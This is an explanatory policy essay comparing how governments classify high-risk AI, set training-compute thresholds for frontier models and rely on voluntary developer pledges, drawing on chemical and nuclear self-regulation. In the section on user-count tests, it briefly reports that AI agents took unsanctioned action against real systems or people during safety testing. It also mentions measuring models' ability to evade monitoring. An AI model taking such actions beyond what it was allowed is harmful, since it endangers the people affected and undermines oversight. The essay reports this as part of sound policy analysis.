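In a 2023 white paper, the British government decided against a general AI law. It set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, and asked regulators to apply them with the powers they already have. The medicines regulator therefore deals with AI in medical devices, the financial regulator with AI in lending, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) with any AI that processes personal data. Each regulator judges whether a use is dangerous enough to need special treatment.

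Japan's AI law, in full effect since 1 September 2025, has no category of risky systems. Its purpose is to promote AI research and use. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice or guidance, but the law has no fines.

China regulates by type of service, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and generative AI (2023). The strictest duties fall largely on services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. A popular video app therefore attracts more scrutiny than most hiring tools. The rules also protect individuals. Platforms that use algorithms to assign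 work to delivery riders must respect the riders' rights to pay and rest, and the law on personal data requires automated decisions about people to be transparent and fair.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defines a federal agency's AI system as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, have a human oversee it, and give people a way to appeal. If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer. The memorandum places no duties on private companies that use the same software.

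| Government | What triggers the category | Who classifies | Before use | Highest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Intended use on a list, or safety role in a product | Provider | Conformity assessment | €15m or 3% of turnover for high-risk breaches | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| South Korea | Listed area and significant effect on safety or rights | Company; ministry can confirm | Notice to users, safety measures | KRW 30m | 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year |
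| Colorado | Material influence on a consequential decision | Company | Notice | $20,000 per violation | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Vietnam | Prime minister's list of 46 systems | Provider, which notifies the ministry | Conformity assessment | No amount in the law | Law 1 March 2026; list 15 August 2026 |
| Brazil (Senate bill) | Use on a list that regulators can extend | Company; regulators can reclassify | Impact assessment | R$50m or 2% of Brazilian revenue | Not law when the Senate passed it |
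| Japan | No category | Nobody | No special duty | None | 1 September 2025 |
| UK | No category | Each regulator within its field | Depends on existing law | £17.5m or 4% of turnover under data protection law | Existing laws |
| China | Type of service and influence on the public | Provider and internet regulator | Security assessment for influential services | Varies; CNY 50m or 5% of turnover under data law | Service rules from March 2022 |
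| US federal agencies | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The agency | Testing and impact assessment | None; agency must stop or get a waiver | April 2025 |

### The applicant-ranking program in four places

A program that scores job applicants for a supermarket chain is high-risk in the EU, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. It would probably be high-impact in South Korea too, because recruitment is on that country's list and a low score can end an applicant's chances. But the software firm could start selling the program there once it had done its own review, taken the required safety measures and prepared its notice to users. It would not need a conformity assessment or an entry in a public database.

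The supermarket's position in South Korea is less clear. The Act regulates companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services using somebody else's AI. On a plain reading, a chain that only runs the program on its own applicants does neither, so it would count only as a user. The notice would then go to the chain, and the Act would not obviously require anyone to tell the applicants. They could still ask for an explanation of the result, to the extent that is technically and reasonably feasible. In the EU, the employer must tell applicants that it is using the program.

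Colorado's new law also covers hiring. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to start identifying which of their hiring and promotion tools the law covers. Coverage here depends on whether the score "materially influences" the decision, which it almost certainly does if a recruiter reads only the top of the list. The chain would then have to give applicants notice and human review, but SB 26-189 would not make the firm or the chain check beforehand whether the program marks down older applicants. The EU requires the provider to do this check before sale. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but mostly after an applicant had lost a job opportunity and suspected discrimination.

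Vietnam would treat the program most differently. Its list of high-risk systems doesn't include recruitment, so the program is probably low-risk, and the firm could sell it without an assessment or a notification. But Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* also describes general criteria, such as the number of people affected, and doesn't make clear whether an unlisted system that meets them could be high-risk. On the other hand, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) notes that some systems for internal use may fall outside the high-risk rules. A cautious firm could ask the ministry for guidance.

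In the UK, the firm does not have to classify the program. The chain is liable under equality law if the ranking discriminates unlawfully. Both companies also have duties under data protection law, which can require a company to carry out an assessment before it processes personal data in risky ways. A company could therefore be fined much more over the program in the UK than in South Korea, even though only South Korea has a special category for it.

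### Lists and sector regulators

The main argument for listing high-risk uses in advance is predictability. A company can find out whether the rules apply before it spends money on a product, and so can the people the product will assess. For example, Vietnam's list includes the allocation of take-off and landing slots, but only at international airports with more than five million passengers a year, and only if no slot coordinator can review the result. An airport's lawyer could quickly tell whether that entry applies.

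Companies get this precision only once the government publishes the list. Vietnamese companies had to classify their systems from 1 March, but the government didn't issue the list until four months later. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins found that the ministry hadn't yet launched the portal companies were supposed to use to notify it. A list this specific can also easily omit whole fields. Vietnam's list doesn't cover hiring or insurance, although the law's definition of high-risk is broad enough to include a hiring program that unfairly rejects thousands of people.

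Broader lists have fewer gaps, but they are harder to apply. South Korea's list includes recruitment, but a company still has to judge whether its tool significantly affects applicants. The ministry missed its June 2025 target for publishing a draft decree on such questions, and the draft it released that September still left the definition unclear, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry published its practical guidelines on high-impact AI on the day the Act took effect.

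Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect, so nobody learned whether companies could tell if the law applied to them. The new law still lists the domains it covers, and *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that it still applies broadly to consequential decisions. Colorado mostly dropped the duties that came with the high-risk category, which suggests that the cost of compliance was a bigger problem than the list of domains.

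The case for sector regulators is that they know their field. An aviation authority understands the danger of software clearing two aircraft for the same runway, but it would be a poor judge of how to test a hiring tool for bias. Vera Lúcia Raposo's doubts about the EU's cross-sector standards also support this argument.

There is some evidence from Britain that this can work without an AI law. The ICO audited several providers of AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from details such as their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. No regulator has yet built a comparable public record on hiring tools under South Korea's or Vietnam's new law.

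Still, the providers had agreed to the audits, and the tools were already in use. The ICO is also a data protection regulator, and Britain has no regulator for recruitment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, warned in 2023 that it was unclear who would apply the government's AI principles in fields like recruitment. A sector approach works best where a strong regulator already exists, as in aviation or medicine, and hiring is one of the fields it suits least. This is a good argument for Brazil's combination, in which the law names the high-risk uses and sector regulators work out what the duties mean in practice, as long as someone is clearly responsible for uses without a sector regulator, such as hiring.

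## When does a model itself count as high-risk?

Lists of high-risk uses and sector regulators don't work well for general-purpose models, whose dangers don't depend on a declared purpose. A few governments therefore regulate the most capable of these models directly, mostly identifying them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while California, New York and South Korea set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

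### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act classifies the most dangerous models under "systemic risk" rather than "high-risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

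The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes this broad definition more concrete by listing risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the list as ranging from major accidents to loss of control over AI and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A developer still couldn't easily tell from the definition whether the rules cover its model, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will, and it takes on extra duties to test the model, reduce its risks and secure it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to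 these duties.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

When American and European officials settled on these numbers in 2023, developers had for years been getting more capable models from larger training runs. Nobody had a reliable test for whether a model was dangerous, but the operations used to train it were easy to count.

Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. A developer has to plan its computing before training, so it knows in advance whether the rules will apply. Outsiders can roughly check the figure if they know how many chips the developer used and for how long. California wrote these preferences into SB 53. The section reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that other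 parties can verify.

A high enough line also exempts almost everyone. The software firm with the applicant-ranking program would never come near it.

### What each threshold triggers

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Provider can contest; Commission can designate other models | Notification and systemic-risk duties |
| US order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Reports to the federal government on training, security and red-teaming |
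| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Transparency report; above the revenue line, also a published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and incident reports |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Further criteria set by the science ministry | Risk management and safety measures |

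California's two-part test emerged from changes that lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The technology department can now only recommend that the legislature make changes, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

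New York started with a more complicated test. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million to make by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought the test close to California's. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

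### How to work out a model's compute

For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on, often words or parts of words. To predict the next token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

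Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta used almost four times the EU threshold of computing power to train its model, but well under half of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and California's after about 41 trillion.

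An inspector could also check the figure using the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they do 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they would reach 3.8 × 10^25 in about 69 days and 10^26 in about six months. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Few companies could afford the roughly $140 million needed for 10^26.

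Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the compute that triggers the EU presumption, even though V3 was among the strongest openly available models at the time and became the base for the reasoning model R1.

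The laws also count computing power used outside the main training run. California includes what the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU includes what is used before release to improve the model, such as by generating synthetic training data.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for the thresholds

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives lawmakers a reason to doubt the higher threshold. It reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so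 counting those stages doesn't push these models over the threshold.

Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so releasing it doesn't by itself require a transparency report. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because one model above that threshold is enough to bring a company under the law. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models exceeded 10^26, which is consistent with Kaplan's use of "most". But a company that kept every model below the threshold would not be covered, regardless of its models' capabilities or its revenue.

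New York's and South Korea's thresholds have the same weakness. The revoked federal order also would not have required reports on most of the 2026 Claude models, unless they were trained mainly on biological data.

The EU is better placed to cover such models because its threshold is a tenth of California's. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is "considerably" below California's 10^26 but three times the EU's 10^25. Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many Claude models fall below the EU threshold, but the Commission could designate those models even though they avoid the presumption.

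In October 2025, the main worry about California's compute threshold was that it would cover too many models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicted that cheaper computing and heavy investment could push more models over the threshold and extend the law beyond the leading companies. The threshold could cover too many models and still miss capable ones, since a well-funded company with mediocre methods could be covered while a more efficient competitor with a better model is not.

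### Why the same compute buys more each year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer training operations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient.

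If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 less than four years from now. This is a rough guide at best, because the largest runs studied used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold, and covered only pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text.

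Nesov's guesses illustrate the same problem at full scale. He supposes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, the threshold at which SB 53 starts to apply. He infers this from public data, and his earlier estimate for another Claude model was apparently too high, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

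Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success, makes raw compute totals even harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 in pretraining but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so small gaps mean little, but it seems clear that an extra operation of reinforcement learning can improve capability more than an extra operation of pretraining. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and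 reinforcement learning.

The thresholds count the operations used in training, but not those a model uses once it is at work. A model that can spend hours trying different approaches to a hard problem often does better than the same model with a few minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* showed that raising the cap on this kind of computing changes both how capable an agent appears and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A customer with a large budget could therefore draw out abilities that the model's training compute did not indicate.

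### Other ways to draw the line

Regulators could instead test what a model can do, and count it as high-risk if, say, it can break into a well-defended company network without help. Anthropic now favours something like this. According to Radar Digital, the company's proposal combines tests of a model's final capabilities with measures of how well the model can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems, and gives independent evaluators access to developers' internal processes.

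Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about, but a developer can't run them until the model exists, so it wouldn't know before training whether the law applied. The results also depend on the tester's skill and budget. A dangerous model can pass if the test gives it too little computing power, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to provide more.

Designation lets a regulator decide case by case. The EU has this power as a backup, and the Commission can use it on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can consider benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the model's reach. Designation would be a sensible way to handle a model like DeepSeek's V3. But the regulator must first know about the model, then gather evidence and defend its decision against a company with good lawyers. Developers also dislike the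 uncertainty, which helps explain why California's legislature took the power away from the state's attorney general.

Other proposals base the test on the company's finances. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The leading developers would easily meet this test. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. But harm comes from the model, and a small company can own a dangerous one. A revenue test is worse here than a spending test, since a start-up can have billions from investors and no revenue. California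 partly avoids this problem by putting some duties on every developer above the compute threshold.

A fourth possible criterion is the number of users, which the AI Act treats as evidence of reach. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model, the Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. User numbers are a good guide to harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice, but they are useless for an unreleased model. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during testing. Counting customers would not have identified any of those agents as risky. It is also impossible to reliably count the users of a model with published weights.

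None of these tests could replace compute on its own. The best arrangement is probably to use a fairly low compute threshold to identify models that need a closer look, then capability tests to decide which of them need strict rules. Regulators would also be able to designate models that fall below the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would have left out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The EU's system is already fairly close to this arrangement.

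The main objection to a low threshold is cost. In October 2026, Anthropic's draft of a federal AI safety bill set the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks replied that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November, he argued that leading models use about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb the costs much more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

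Kaplan's statement four days later weakened the first part of that argument, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed compute threshold, if they exceeded it at all. Sacks's argument about small companies is stronger. A training run that crosses 10^25 costs about $14 million, and less as chips improve, so many start-ups could eventually do one. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by requiring only basic tests and a short report from small developers above the threshold, much as California does with its revenue test.

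California's compute threshold may soon matter less. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. That power would depend on what a model does rather than how much compute went into it.

### How twenty jurisdictions treat general-purpose models

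Compute thresholds are rare outside the United States and the EU. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 "middle powers", which matter in AI governance but host no frontier developer. These were the EU and 19 others, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious-incident reporting, and noted when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The study leaves out companies' voluntary commitments and military AI.

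Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI; Peru, South Africa and Switzerland do not. Only 42 of the 101 documents in the study contain a definition, and most of those 42 are not binding. Fifteen of the 20 binding legal instruments impose obligations without defining the kind of AI involved.

In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition, a model is covered if it matches a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan, for example, define generative AI by what it produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold and a power to designate models. Developers there can start by calculating whether a model meets the threshold, rather than having to argue about how the definition's wording applies.

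The EU's regime was found to be the most complete, but this result was likely from the start because the researchers based their framework partly on the AI Act. They also chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, and warn against generalising from them to other countries.

Even allowing for these limits, there is a large gap between general statements and actual duties on developers. Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require providers to assess these risks. Only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction in the study outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

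## Why do governments ask for promises instead of passing laws?

Few governments have laws specifying how developers must test the most capable models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American courts' oversight of sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. It describes developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six, and as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. The second claim understates the duties the EU imposes on developers of general-purpose models, but it is fair for most other places.

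### What governments gain

Promises can take effect sooner than laws. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will start to apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them, while the companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors within about three months of signing.

A president also doesn't need a majority in the legislature to get a promise. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, note that voluntary schemes appeal to American environmental officials partly because they don't require an act of Congress. Similarly, a White House that can't get an AI bill through both chambers can still ask the chief executives of a few AI companies to sign voluntary commitments.

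Governments also often know less than the companies. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US national commission concluded that no public body could match the industry's depth of expertise, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. The gap is at least as large in AI. Officials who don't know which tests would reveal a dangerous model can't write a good law requiring those tests, but they can ask developers to try some and publish the results.

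Governments also prefer promises because they fear that a law could lose them an industry, or a lead over a rival country. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report Dario Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow AI down. A pledge is unlikely to drive a company away, because the company has to agree to it. For the same reason, the government mostly gets terms that the company is willing to accept.

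### What companies gain

Protecting their reputation is an obvious motive for companies to make promises. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that they appear in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider unsafe. The American chemical industry was one of these. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless company also hurt careful ones.

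Companies may also hope that a promise will delay or prevent a law. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls the threat of regulation the most obvious pressure on companies, and says the chemical manufacturers' association gave it as one of its reasons for acting. If a law is passed anyway, the promise can influence its contents. A developer that has already written a safety framework would rather have the law require that framework than something new. Membership of a recognised scheme can also help a company argue in court, after an accident, that it wasn't negligent.

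Some companies want to be more careful but can't do it alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026, the heads of the largest AI developers said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to the same. A joint promise is valuable to such companies largely because their rivals make it too.

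### Why companies break promises they would like everyone to keep

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, both promise to hold back each new model for three months of outside testing. The table gives each company's payoff in invented points, with A's first.

| | B keeps the promise | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B keeps its promise, company A gets 3 points by doing the same but 4 by releasing its model early and taking B's customers. If B drops its promise, A gets 0 points by keeping its own and 1 by dropping it. A therefore gains one point by dropping its promise whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both drop their promises and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. This is a free-rider problem, in which each company wants to benefit from the industry's restraint without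 holding back itself.

A penalty solves the problem if it outweighs the extra point on average:

chance of detection × penalty > 1

With a penalty of 5, someone has to detect more than one in five broken promises to deter developers from breaking them. If outsiders catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be above 10. If there is no penalty, even catching every broken promise won't deter developers.

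Companies that face the same choice every year have another reason to keep their promises. Suppose A and B would each drop their promise for good after seeing the other do so. If A drops its promise first, it gains one point this year but loses two in every later year, so it loses overall unless it cares very little about the future. This deters A only if B would notice. A developer may also care little about later years if it expects next year's model to decide who wins the market.

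Some groups punish free riders themselves. Lenox gives the example of lobstermen in parts of New England cutting the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfish. Companies have fewer options because antitrust law stops them from jointly boycotting a competitor, and fines between competitors would worry the authorities. A member that dislikes its punishment can also leave the scheme.

### The chemical industry's promise

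The chemical manufacturers' association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Every member had to adopt the scheme, and its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

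King and Lenox tested whether the scheme worked. They matched the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government to data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The data ran from 1987, before the scheme began, to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

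Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the data are better evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association looking only at its own members could have reported great success.

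In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firms that chose to join the scheme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme.

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. Another statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

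Promises may work better against accidents than against pollution because an accident is hard to hide and damages the company's own plant, while a little extra pollution mostly harms other people. Other companies also have a strong interest in preventing accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the companies set up their self-regulatory body. If that explanation is right, promises work best for failures that would hurt the company anyway.

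The association tried to fix this by making outside audits compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents.

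The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety goals, but the standard did not set an emissions level that the company had to reach. The outside auditors in the White House accord are also meant to review internal controls, so they could confirm that a developer follows its own procedures without judging whether its models are safe.

### The nuclear operators' inspections

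After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear operators set up something stricter, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect their own plants. Slides on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe its reviews as intrusive and comprehensive. Operators lend staff to the inspection teams and help develop the standards, but INPO sets them and takes problems directly to chief executives.

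INPO visited each plant about once every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors. INPO had no legal power over the operators and relied on peer pressure. It sent its reports to every member, so the others would know if a plant was badly run. It also sent them to an insurer that the operators sponsored. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the official regulator, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

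The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backed up INPO. It licenses plants, ran about 6,000 inspections a year of its own and could fine operators. King and Lenox call it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely. They recount that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

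The nuclear scheme had inspectors who visited plants, consequences for operators that did badly, and a regulator that could shut a plant. Responsible Care began with none of these. In terms of the two-company example, INPO raised the chance of detection, while the insurer and the NRC supplied the penalty. The chemical industry's later auditors may have improved detection a little, but there was still little penalty.

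The evidence that INPO made plants safer is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, because INPO inspected every plant and left no uninspected ones for comparison. Rees judged it highly successful, but Greenpeace points out that it failed to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002 and that it operates without public transparency. INPO argued that operators would be less candid if it published its findings. Nuclear operators also had less reason to cheat, because there were few of them and regulation limited the competition between them, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the inspections.

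The arrangement has at least lasted. The NRC and INPO jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (NRC, 2026) on nuclear safety.

### A first step, or a substitute for law

The best argument for pledges is that somebody has to start before anyone knows what a good rule would be. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, including football referees and automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. Almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision started as an agreement among the banks and later became law. The list seems to include only safeguards that lasted, though, so it can't show how many similar efforts failed to last.

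On this view, a law passed in 2023 would have locked in tests that developers barely knew how to run. With a pledge, companies write down what they will do, so outsiders can criticise it and legislators can copy the parts that work. If the argument is right, pledges should become more specific over time and legislators should borrow from them. Companies that keep their promises should also support such laws, which would require little more of them and bind their rivals.

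The opposing argument is that a pledge does most to make legislation look unnecessary just after an accident or a scandal, when legislators are most likely to act. By the time the pledge has visibly failed, the public may have lost interest and the companies may be richer and harder to regulate. If this argument is right, companies will offer pledges when a bill threatens them and then oppose statutes with much the same content, and legislatures and regulators will do less after a pledge than before it.

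The older industries give some support to each. In 1988, government rules covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care originally required, and by 2002 they covered 75%, according to Vidovic and colleagues. The promise didn't prevent regulation permanently, but the change took 14 years, and nobody can tell whether the rules would have come sooner without the promise.

Self-regulation displaced a small amount of government oversight in the nuclear industry. The NRC ran ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to three to six a year because INPO, the industry's own safety organization, was doing similar work. GAO also found about 12 cases over two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators. The NRC's notices were public and INPO's were not, so people living near the plants lost information that the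 industry had. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless.

The evidence from AI doesn't clearly favor either argument. Several American states have passed frontier AI laws since the first White House pledges in 2023, which counts against the idea that promises stop legislation. At the federal level, David Sacks has treated the 2026 accord as sufficient, which is close to what the critics predict. A pledge seems reasonable as a first step while a legislature is still working on a law, but not if officials present it as the final arrangement.

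### How AI developers compare

Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few in number. The oil spill commission counted 26 American companies with nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News, and only six companies signed the White House accord. As in the nuclear industry, a disaster at one developer would probably damage the others' reputations and bring regulation on all of them, so each has a reason to care how the rest behave.

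AI developers, however, compete far more fiercely than nuclear operators, who could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other. AI developers sell similar products to the same people and have committed to heavy future spending to do it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A developer with that much to pay for could gain a great deal by dropping a promise, so the penalty would have to be correspondingly large.

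An AI developer in the United States also doesn't need the equivalent of a reactor licence, so the threat behind its voluntary commitments is weaker. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which sets out Andrew King's research, finds that the more effective schemes have outside pressure, either from campaign groups or from the threat of regulation, as well as impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. AI developers have plenty of forums, but outside pressure and impartial checks are harder to find.

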